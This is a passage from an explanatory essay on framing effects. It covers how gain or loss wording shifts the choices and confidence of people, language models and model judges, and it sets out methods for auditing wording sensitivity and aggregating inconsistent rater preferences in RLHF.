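A model that picks the bet 90% of the time in the gain version and 15% in the loss version scores 0.95, so the formula rewards switching bets. This makes most sense if the loss version turned every prize into an equal loss, making the better bet the worse one. Winning $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes, so the two versions would not be an example of equivalence framing.

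The measure would also give odd scores to the behaviour that the disease problem made famous. Someone who always takes a sure gain and always gambles to avoid a sure loss would score 1, the highest possible, while someone who always chooses the sure option would score 0. People's good scores on this measure therefore don't mean that they would resist framing in the disease problem.

The results for reasoning models also seem to conflict with the advice study. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its advice changed with the wording in 32.6% of cases. The advice from GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.1, changed in 33.4% of cases.

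One possible explanation is that the bets had a best answer that a model could calculate, while the advice depended on values that the user had not stated. A 70% chance of $100 is worth $70 on average, and a model can compare that with the other bet. The startup question gives no such figures. If success would earn the user $2,000 and failure would cost the whole $8,000, the average result is

0.6 × $2,000 − 0.4 × $8,000 = −$2,000

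If success would earn $20,000, the average result is a gain of $8,800. The 60% chance of success is consistent with either recommendation, and the user may also care more about keeping the savings than about the average. Even a model that is good at arithmetic therefore has little basis for choosing between the recommendations.

If this explanation is right, reasoning models should also be sensitive to wording on other problems that have no calculable answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) provides some evidence that they are. Kraishan gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, 30 management problems designed to reveal six human biases. Reasoning models were no less biased overall than comparable models that answered directly, and bias did not reliably fall as a model reasoned for longer. On the framing problems, all seven models shifted in the opposite direction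 to people, whereas in the advice study the loss wording made models more cautious. Only five of the problems concerned framing, and Kraishan cites earlier work in which two reasoning models resisted it better than others.

Bose (2026), however, in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the disease problem and an invented equivalent about a logistics failure. Neither option in the disease problem has the better payoff, since both save the same number of people on average. The model still showed almost no framing effect unless it was told which psychological effect the experiment was about. So a model's answers can be stable even when no option has the best payoff. Perhaps a model is stable whenever it has a firm rule, such as taking the highest average or preferring certainty, and wording matters when the question leaves the rule open.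 That is only a conjecture, and Bose tested framing on a single model.

The available answers may also explain part of the conflict. A choice between two bets has no "uncertain" option, whereas 98.1% of the changes in advice involved "uncertain". Gemini 2.5 Pro switched directly between yes and no in only 0.21% of cases, and GPT-5 in 1.47%. Both models look steady if only these direct reversals count, although they might have reversed more often if they had been forced to choose. Wording beyond the gain or loss sentence also matters, since Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice in only 14.1% of cases in the smaller test with conversational prompts.

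None of these studies ran the direct test, which would add the payoffs and the user's goal to half of the advice questions and allow the answer "uncertain" in only half of each resulting set. If stating the payoffs made the reasoning models' answers more consistent, the missing values were the cause. If removing "uncertain" made them more consistent, the apparent conflict came largely from the answer format.

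### When the answer stays the same but the confidence changes

The three studies mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones had overtaken by the end of 2026. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the latest tests, run in the autumn of 2026 on a more specialised system, Jev 1.13.0. Jev is built to make quick decisions for other software and returns a choice with probabilities instead of written text.

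Framing barely affected Jev's choices on the original disease problem. It chose the sure option in all 500 trials under the gain wording and in 97% under the loss wording. But the loss wording raised the probability it gave to the gamble by an average of 34 points. In an adapted version, Jev chose the sure option every time, and the loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by about 11 points.

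Those hidden shifts can change whether software acts on its own or asks a person. With two options, Jev calculates its confidence as 2p − 1, where p is the higher of the two probabilities. On the original problem, average confidence fell from about 90% under the gain wording to between 16% and 25% under the loss wording. At these averages, software that acts on its own only when confidence is above 50% would act under the gain wording and ask a person under the loss wording. On the adapted problem, confidence rose from 32–43% under the gain wording to 57–60% under the loss wording, so the software would do the reverse.

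The adapted problem also shows why a good result on a textbook example is weak evidence. The disease problem probably appears many times in models' training data. Imperatrice and colleagues found an even starker case with a famous probability puzzle. Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 trials but got an adapted version wrong in all 500.

### Models that judge other models

Developers increasingly use models as judges, for instance to decide whether an answer is accurate or whether an agent behaved safely. If developers train a model on those judgements, the wording of the judge's instructions can become part of the reward, just as the wording of a human rater's form can.

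Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 models opposite versions of the same question, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A model contradicted itself if it gave the same answer to both. GPT-5 did so in 5.8% of cases on average, and in 10.7% when judging whether a response gave real help towards a forbidden goal. Some very small models contradicted themselves more than half the time. Llama models tended to answer yes, and OpenAI's tended to answer no. If a developer uses a model that leans towards no, asking "Is this toxic?" will find less toxicity than asking "Is this non-toxic?" *DeFrame* (2026) found that positive and negative wordings also gave substantially different results in tests for social bias.

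Hwang and colleagues did not subtract the contradictions that would arise from repeating the same question. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) corrected for these in *JudgeSense*, which tested 25 judges. They gave each judge the same item under two wordings of the instruction, repeated the prompts, and measured how much lower agreement was between wordings than between repeats of the same prompt. The average drop was 18.1 percentage points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true. It was 4.5 points for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages, but these two drops did not clearly exceed the 2 points that the researchers considered important.

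Much of the trouble with coherence came from the rating scale. When the researchers reduced the five ratings to high and low, the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Asking for a simple verdict may therefore be better than asking for a score if the decision doesn't need the finer distinctions.

Among recent judges, rewording the prompt reduced self-agreement on coherence ratings by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 7.2 for Kimi K3 and 18.0 for Claude Opus 4.7. A small drop can be misleading. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 5.4 points, but it agreed with itself on just 67% of coherence ratings when the prompt was identical, so it had less agreement to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues declined to interpret results from judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time. Self-agreement also varied with the surrounding software. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself on 99.8% of repeated coherence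 ratings when the researchers called it directly, but on only 68.4% when they ran it inside an agent program.

The benchmark included no OpenAI models and used ordinary paraphrases rather than gain and loss wordings. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) fills part of the first gap. Its judges read a written policy and a record of an agent's actions, then called the actions safe or unsafe. The researchers rewrote the policy in ways that three people agreed left its meaning unchanged. Moving the exceptions to the front changed 9.1% more of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts than repeating the original prompt did. Another rewrite described safe conduct before unsafe conduct and pushed three of the four smaller judges towards "safe". The researchers considered this rewrite only nearly equivalent to the original because it might alter the default verdict.

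The most advanced judge that Weng and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6-sol, changed its verdicts no more often after an equivalent rewrite of the policy than after a plain repeat. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, it changed 59% of its verdicts, always from unsafe to safe. So it responded to the policy's meaning but not to these changes in wording. Weng and colleagues still call it fragile, partly because 31% of its changed verdicts concerned clear cases. But since rewriting did not increase the number of changes, ordinary inconsistency explains them better than framing does. The result comes from one model on 200 cases, but it suggests that sensitivity to wording may decline as judges improve.

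### Asking a model for advice

Suppose an overseer wants a model's recommendation on whether to move a company's customer-support agent to a new version tonight. Tests suggest an 80% chance that the move will go smoothly and a 20% chance that it will interrupt the service.

The overseer should begin by writing a standard version of the question that states the probability of both outcomes and what each would involve. This version should leave out anything that favours an answer, such as an earlier verdict or a hidden assumption. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that a previous score left in the prompt can affect a judge's next one. An example of a hidden assumption is "What is the safest way to switch tonight?", which takes the decision to switch for granted. *FramingQA* treats such assumptions as a separate problem because a model may reason carefully from a false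 premise. Stating both probabilities would not correct that premise.

The standard version prevents the gain or loss wording from changing the answer, but it also hides whether the answer would have changed. To find out, the overseer can also ask the one-sided versions in separate conversations, one mentioning only the 80% chance of a smooth move and the other only the 20% chance of an interruption. Each version needs several repeats to show how much the answers vary even when the wording stays the same. The overseer can also reverse the two halves of the standard version.

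When comparing the answers, the overseer should look at any probabilities or risk scores as well as the recommendation, because these numbers can shift while the recommendation stays the same. The model's explanations are less useful. Hwang's team found that model judges often defended contradictory verdicts with flawed reasoning, much as people in Wu's choice-blindness experiment defended choices they had not made.

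Suppose the model says yes when it reads about a smooth move and "uncertain" when it reads about an interruption. The likeliest gap in the question is how bad an interruption would be. If a smooth move tonight is worth 1 unit compared with waiting, and an interruption would cost h units, switching is better on average when

0.8 × 1 > 0.2 × h

which means when h is below 4. An overseer who thinks an interruption would be twice as bad as a smooth move would be good should switch, and one who thinks it would be ten times as bad should wait. Nothing in the test results can settle that. The overseer has to supply the value, add it to the question and try both wordings again. If the recommendation still depends on the wording, the overseer should make the decision without it.

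A recommendation that never changes also needs checking, because the model may have supplied the missing value itself. The overseer can ask how bad an interruption would have to be for the model to recommend waiting, and compare the answer with 4.

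## Testing how far answers depend on wording and acting on the result

A company can measure how much people's answers depend on the wording of a question by giving different versions to different people. Suppose it makes an email assistant and wants to know whether the assistant should send routine replies without approval. In a trial, users sent 94 of every 100 drafts unchanged and corrected the other 6. The company plans to survey its users and allow automatic sending if at least 60% agree. Before relying on the survey, it should test whether the wording of the question affects the answers.

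### Running an audit

The company begins by writing a gain version, which says that 94 of 100 drafts needed no correction, and a loss version, which says that 6 of 100 drafts needed correction. It should also paraphrase each version while keeping it a gain or a loss, for instance by writing that users "changed nothing in 94 drafts" or "changed something in 6". If answers differ as much between two gain paraphrases as between a gain and a loss version, the gain or loss wording is probably not the main cause.

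A computer should then assign each person a version at random. If the company used the gain wording one week and the loss wording the next, a news story about a misdirected email could cause a difference in answers unrelated to the wording.

An audit should repeat some questions with the wording unchanged, as a baseline for how often answers vary anyway. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, using pairs of kidney patients much like those in the later study by Keswani and colleagues. In the larger of their two experiments, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three that divided people. An audit that repeats only easy questions will therefore underestimate ordinary inconsistency on the hard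 ones.

Those percentages also need converting before they can serve as a baseline. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, two answers to the same question will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A company that measures the share of people who change their answer between two wordings should compare that share with a baseline converted in this way.

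The company also has to choose a tolerable gap before it sees any answers, or it may decide that whatever gap it finds is acceptable. Suppose earlier surveys found about 70% support for automatic sending. A shift of less than 10 points would leave support above the 60% threshold, so 10 points is a sensible limit.

Finally, the company should report the gap with a confidence interval. Suppose 390 people see each version, and 71% agree under the gain wording and 63% under the loss wording. The gap is 8 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 15. The wording probably makes a difference, and the company can't rule out a gap above its limit.

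Checking only whether the majority stayed the same would also be a mistake. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) discuss an experiment in which 54% of people took the gamble under the gain wording and 81% under the loss wording. The original researcher saw no framing effect because most people gambled under both wordings. LeBoeuf and Shafir disagree because the wording changed the share who gambled by 27 points.

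An audit of an AI model follows the same steps, with repeated runs in place of people.

### How many people an audit needs

The required sample depends mostly on the size of the gap. If p and q are the shares choosing an option under the two wordings, the number of people per wording is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The factor 7.85 is about (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (80% power).

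| Shares under the two wordings | Gap in points | People per wording |
|---|---|---|
| 72% and 22% (the original disease problem) | 50 | about 12 |
| 63% and 41% (the average in similar studies) | 22 | about 77 |
| 55% and 45% | 10 | about 390 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 5 | about 1,570 |

Halving the gap a test must detect roughly quadruples the sample it needs. A company that chose its sample size to detect the famous 50-point gap would miss most gaps large enough to affect its decisions. For moral questions, it should probably plan to detect a gap of about 10 points, since the corrected average effect from McDonald et al. (2021), d = 0.22, is about 11 points near an even split.

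To show that a gap is tolerably small, the whole interval has to lie within the limit. A nonsignificant result is not enough, because a small audit will often miss a real gap. Meeting this standard takes more people than detecting a gap as large as the limit. If the wording makes no difference and answers are evenly split, the company needs about 525 people per wording for an 80% chance that a 95% interval will stay within 10 points of zero.

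These figures are numbers of people, and several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. Suppose 50 raters each answer 20 questions, and each rater sees the same wording throughout. If the correlation between one rater's answers is 0.1, the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or 345, independent ones. Choosing the wording separately for each question reduces this problem, but raters may then notice that the wording varies.

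### Showing each person both versions

Comparing separate groups shows only the net effect of wording. A gap of 10 points could mean that the wording changed 10% of people's answers, or that it moved 30% one way and 20% the other. This is one reason to ask the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparisons between groups cannot by themselves show the extent of framing effects on moral judgement.

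Asking both versions creates a different problem, because the first answer influences the second. LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 students both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between and different names for the programmes. Of these students, 72% chose the same programme both times. About 21% switched in the usual direction, taking the sure option under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording, and 7% did the opposite. The gain wording therefore raised the share choosing the sure option by only 14 percentage points.

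The students' first answers show a much larger effect. Of those who began with the gain wording, 25% chose the gamble, compared with 57% of those who began with the loss wording, a gap of 32 points. If both results are correct, the gap must have nearly disappeared in the second answers, presumably because many students repeated their first choice.

Students who said they enjoyed hard thinking were consistent more often than the others (79% versus 65%), but wording affected their first answers just as much. Some of them may have stuck with an option they had chosen because of the first wording.

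Showing people both versions can also overstate the effect. Some of the 28% who switched would probably have changed their answers even if the text had stayed the same, which may partly explain the 7% who switched in the unusual direction. People may also guess that the researcher expects the two versions to produce different answers.

A better audit uses four groups, who see the gain wording twice, the loss wording twice, gain then loss, or loss then gain. Comparing first answers between the two wordings measures the framing gap before any earlier question can affect it. Comparing how often people switch answers when the wording changes and when it is repeated then separates the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency.

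### What inconsistent answers reveal about preferences

Once an audit has found a gap, the company still has to work out what people want. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much it can learn even if each person answered only once. Their method rests on four assumptions:

- Each person prefers one of the options, and the wording does not change which one.
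- Chance determines which wording a person sees.
- Someone who would choose the same option under both wordings really prefers it.
- If the wording affects people's choices, it pushes all of them in the same direction.

In the original disease problem, 72% chose the sure option under the gain wording and 22% under the loss wording. By the last assumption, anyone who chose it under the loss wording would also have chosen it under the gain wording. So 22% of people would choose it either way. Similarly, the 28% who gambled under the gain wording would have gambled under the loss wording too. The remaining 50% would switch. The share of consistent choosers who prefer the sure option is therefore

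0.22 / (0.22 + 0.28) = 0.44

The calculation gives this share without identifying which individuals are consistent.

The share of the whole population that prefers the sure option could be anywhere from 22%, if every switcher really prefers the gamble, to 72%, if every switcher really prefers the sure option. This range includes 50%, so the experiment cannot show which option most people prefer.

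Using 44% as an estimate for everyone means assuming that switchers want the same things as consistent choosers. Goldin and Reck expect this to be false in many cases. For example, people with more at stake may choose more carefully, and they may also want something different.

A company can partly correct for such differences by comparing similar people. Suppose half of its raters are experienced and half are new. Among experienced raters, 50% choose the cautious plan under the gain wording and 40% under the loss wording. Among new raters, 90% and 20% do. The method implies that 44% of consistent experienced raters prefer the cautious plan, compared with 67% of consistent new raters. Pooling all consistent raters gives 50%, because new raters are less often consistent and so make up a smaller share of the pool. Weighting the two groups equally, to match their shares of all raters, raises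 the estimate to 56%. This correction works if switchers and consistent choosers with the same experience have similar preferences.

Goldin and Reck also suggest changing something that affects how easily wording sways people but not what they want, such as time pressure. Suppose hurried raters choose the cautious plan 80% of the time under one wording and 20% under the other, and unhurried raters choose it 70% and 25% of the time. Removing the time pressure raises the share who choose the cautious plan under both wordings from 20% to 25%, and the share who choose it under neither from 20% to 30%. So about a third of the people who became consistent prefer the cautious plan. But time pressure has had mixed effects in framing experiments, so the company would first have to check that it changes the gap between the two wordings.

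Each of the main assumptions about people can fail. Wording can change what someone reasonably prefers if it conveys information about the facts. Consistent choosers can be wrong under both wordings. If neither version of the email question mentions that users can't recall a sent reply, people may agree to automatic sending both times and later regret it. People who form their preferences while answering may have had none beforehand for the method to recover. Goldin and Reck acknowledge the view that inconsistent choosers have no preferences that should count, in which case there is nothing to find beyond the 44%.

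Without the assumption that wording pushes everyone the same way, the share of people who prefer the sure option in the disease problem could be anywhere from 0% to 94%. If 7% of people switch in the opposite direction from most, as in LeBoeuf and Shafir's study, the range is 15% to 79%. Without the assumption, most people could even prefer one option when most chose the other under both wordings.

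Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, take a more cautious approach that does not require a hidden preference behind people's choices. They rank one option above another for a person only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. In the disease problem, this rule ranks the options for the half who answer consistently and leaves them unranked for those who switch. Bernheim and Rangel accept that some choices will remain ambiguous.

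Their rule can still narrow a decision. Suppose an overseer picks setting A over setting C under every wording, but the choice between A and B changes with the wording. The company can drop C and concentrate on the remaining two.

Goldin and Reck object that the rule is hard to use when each person has answered only once, and that it gives no information about switchers, the people whose choices depend on the wording. The rule also becomes harder to satisfy as a company tests more wordings, since one careless answer can remove a ranking. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude choices made in confusing or manipulative conditions. A company that does this should name the conditions before the audit. Otherwise, it could exclude whichever wording produced unwelcome answers.

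### Choosing a response

Averaging over the wordings is easy and prevents any single wording from deciding the result. But the average depends on which wordings the company includes, and people whose answers change with the wording pull it towards 50%. Suppose 40% of people always support a proposal, 10% always oppose it and 50% support it only under the gain wording. Support is 90% under the gain wording and 40% under the other, which averages 65%. If the proposal needs two-thirds support, it fails, although 80% of consistent voters favour it. Goldin and Reck suggest that counting only consistent voters may be the best option in such cases.

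Keeping only consistent answers also makes people easier to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict their participants' kidney decisions, error rates were 5 to 16 points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. But participants who took more of the patients' characteristics into account tended to be less stable, so discarding inconsistent answers could favour people who decide by one or two simple rules over people who weigh more factors. A company can't easily avoid this by recruiting consistent raters, because in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raters' demographics, politics, psychology and behaviour explained almost none of the differences in their consistency.

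Another option is to show people their conflicting answers and let them decide again. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2021) did this with 596 students who had made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. On average, the revised choices were more consistent with almost all of the standard rules of rational choice tested. Framing differences shrank, and students whose answers already matched very rarely changed them when given the chance, so being asked to reconsider did not simply make everyone change their answers. The one rule on which consistency did not improve involved a reference point, which is a concern because gain and loss wordings are thought to work by changing the reference point.

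Reconsidering lets people decide the final answer themselves, but it takes time, and some may change an answer only to look consistent. The order of the wordings can also still affect their answers. Lawson (2021) found that people who saw two versions together were anchored on the one they read first. The company should therefore randomise the order and check whether it affects the final answers.

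Statistical modelling keeps all the data and treats the wording as one of the influences on each answer. It works best when that influence has a correct value. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities changes which of its actions they prefer, and proposes a preference model that includes those beliefs. In one example, a safe action earns 0 points, while a risky one leads to a further choice that earns 10 points if the agent chooses correctly and loses 10 if it doesn't. An agent that chooses correctly 40% of the time would lose 2 points on average by taking the risk, but raters who think it is flawless will train it to take the risk anyway.

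The developer can measure how often the agent chooses correctly and tell raters the result. But no measurement can show whether the gain or the loss wording of the disease problem is the right one. A model can estimate how much each wording shifts people's answers, but someone still has to decide which answer to use.

A company can also leave the objective uncertain and look for a decision that is acceptable across the whole range of answers. In the email survey, support was 63% under one wording and 71% under the other. Both are above the 60% threshold, so the gap may not affect the decision, although with sampling error the true level of support under the first wording could be about 58%. If the range had included 60%, the company could have begun with a limited trial in which users can cancel a reply for ten minutes after the assistant sends it. This approach lets the company admit what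 it doesn't know, but it is less useful when the range is as wide as in the disease problem. Designing the assistant to ask users whenever it is uncertain doesn't avoid framing effects, because the wording of its questions can also affect the answers.

The company can instead have one accountable person decide, which settles the matter and makes it clear who answers for the result. But even an expert can be swayed by wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even high levels of academic expertise did not seem to reduce framing or order effects on the moral dilemmas they studied. Requiring the person to give reasons may not help much either. LeBoeuf and Shafir asked half of 365 students to justify their choices on seven problems and found that this did not generally reduce framing effects. Giving reasons made a significant difference on only one problem, where it was associated with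 a larger framing effect. The person should therefore see both wordings and the audit results before deciding, and record the reasons that decided it.

### Whose judgement the company wants

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three roles that raters can have: extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence or exercising authority. The right response depends on which role the raters have. Evidence can be about facts, such as whether a medical dose is correct, or about a community's views, such as what it finds offensive.

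In his article, the philosopher Steve Coyne uses these roles to decide how developers should choose and instruct raters, check their work and combine their answers. The roles also help in deciding what to do about a wording gap.

| What raters provide | A reasonable response to a wording gap |
|---|---|
| An extension of the designers' judgement | Ask the designers what they meant, then rewrite the instructions |
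| Evidence about facts | Use the wording that gives more accurate answers on cases with known answers |
| Evidence about a community's views | Report the range and keep the inconsistent answers |
| Authority over the system | Show the raters both wordings and let them decide under a rule fixed in advance |

When raters are meant to apply the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule them or remove those who often disagree. OpenAI's researchers took roughly this approach in 2022 when training InstructGPT, an early model built with RLHF. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them. If raters in such a project answer differently when the wording changes, that suggests the instructions do not convey what the designers want. The designers should also answer both versions themselves, because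 the wording may sway them too.

The same filtering would distort a survey of a community's views. People whose answers change with the wording belong to the community, and removing them would make its opinions look more settled than they are. Filtering is easier to justify for factual questions, where the company can check whether the people it keeps are more accurate.

The company's options are most limited when raters are meant to have authority over the decision. Coyne argues that raters can have authority only as a representative group whose decisions the designers do not simply override. If the company picks the wording after seeing the answers, or discards people who answered inconsistently, it takes back part of the decision. Letting the raters reconsider is better because they then make any change themselves. Coyne also warns that a developer can appear to pass responsibility to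 raters while keeping control of the process. A company would do this if it announced that "the public chose" automatic sending without mentioning that the company chose the wording.

Most projects need more than one of these roles, so Coyne recommends dividing the work into separate questions. For the email assistant, the company can look for evidence of factual errors by checking sample drafts against users' records. The designers can use their own judgement about tone. Each user should arguably decide whether the assistant may send their replies without approval, so the company could offer a setting instead of imposing the majority's answer. It would still have to choose the default. Goldin and Reck give a hypothetical example of how much the default can matter, in which 40% of customers share their data if they have to opt in and 65% do if they have to opt out.
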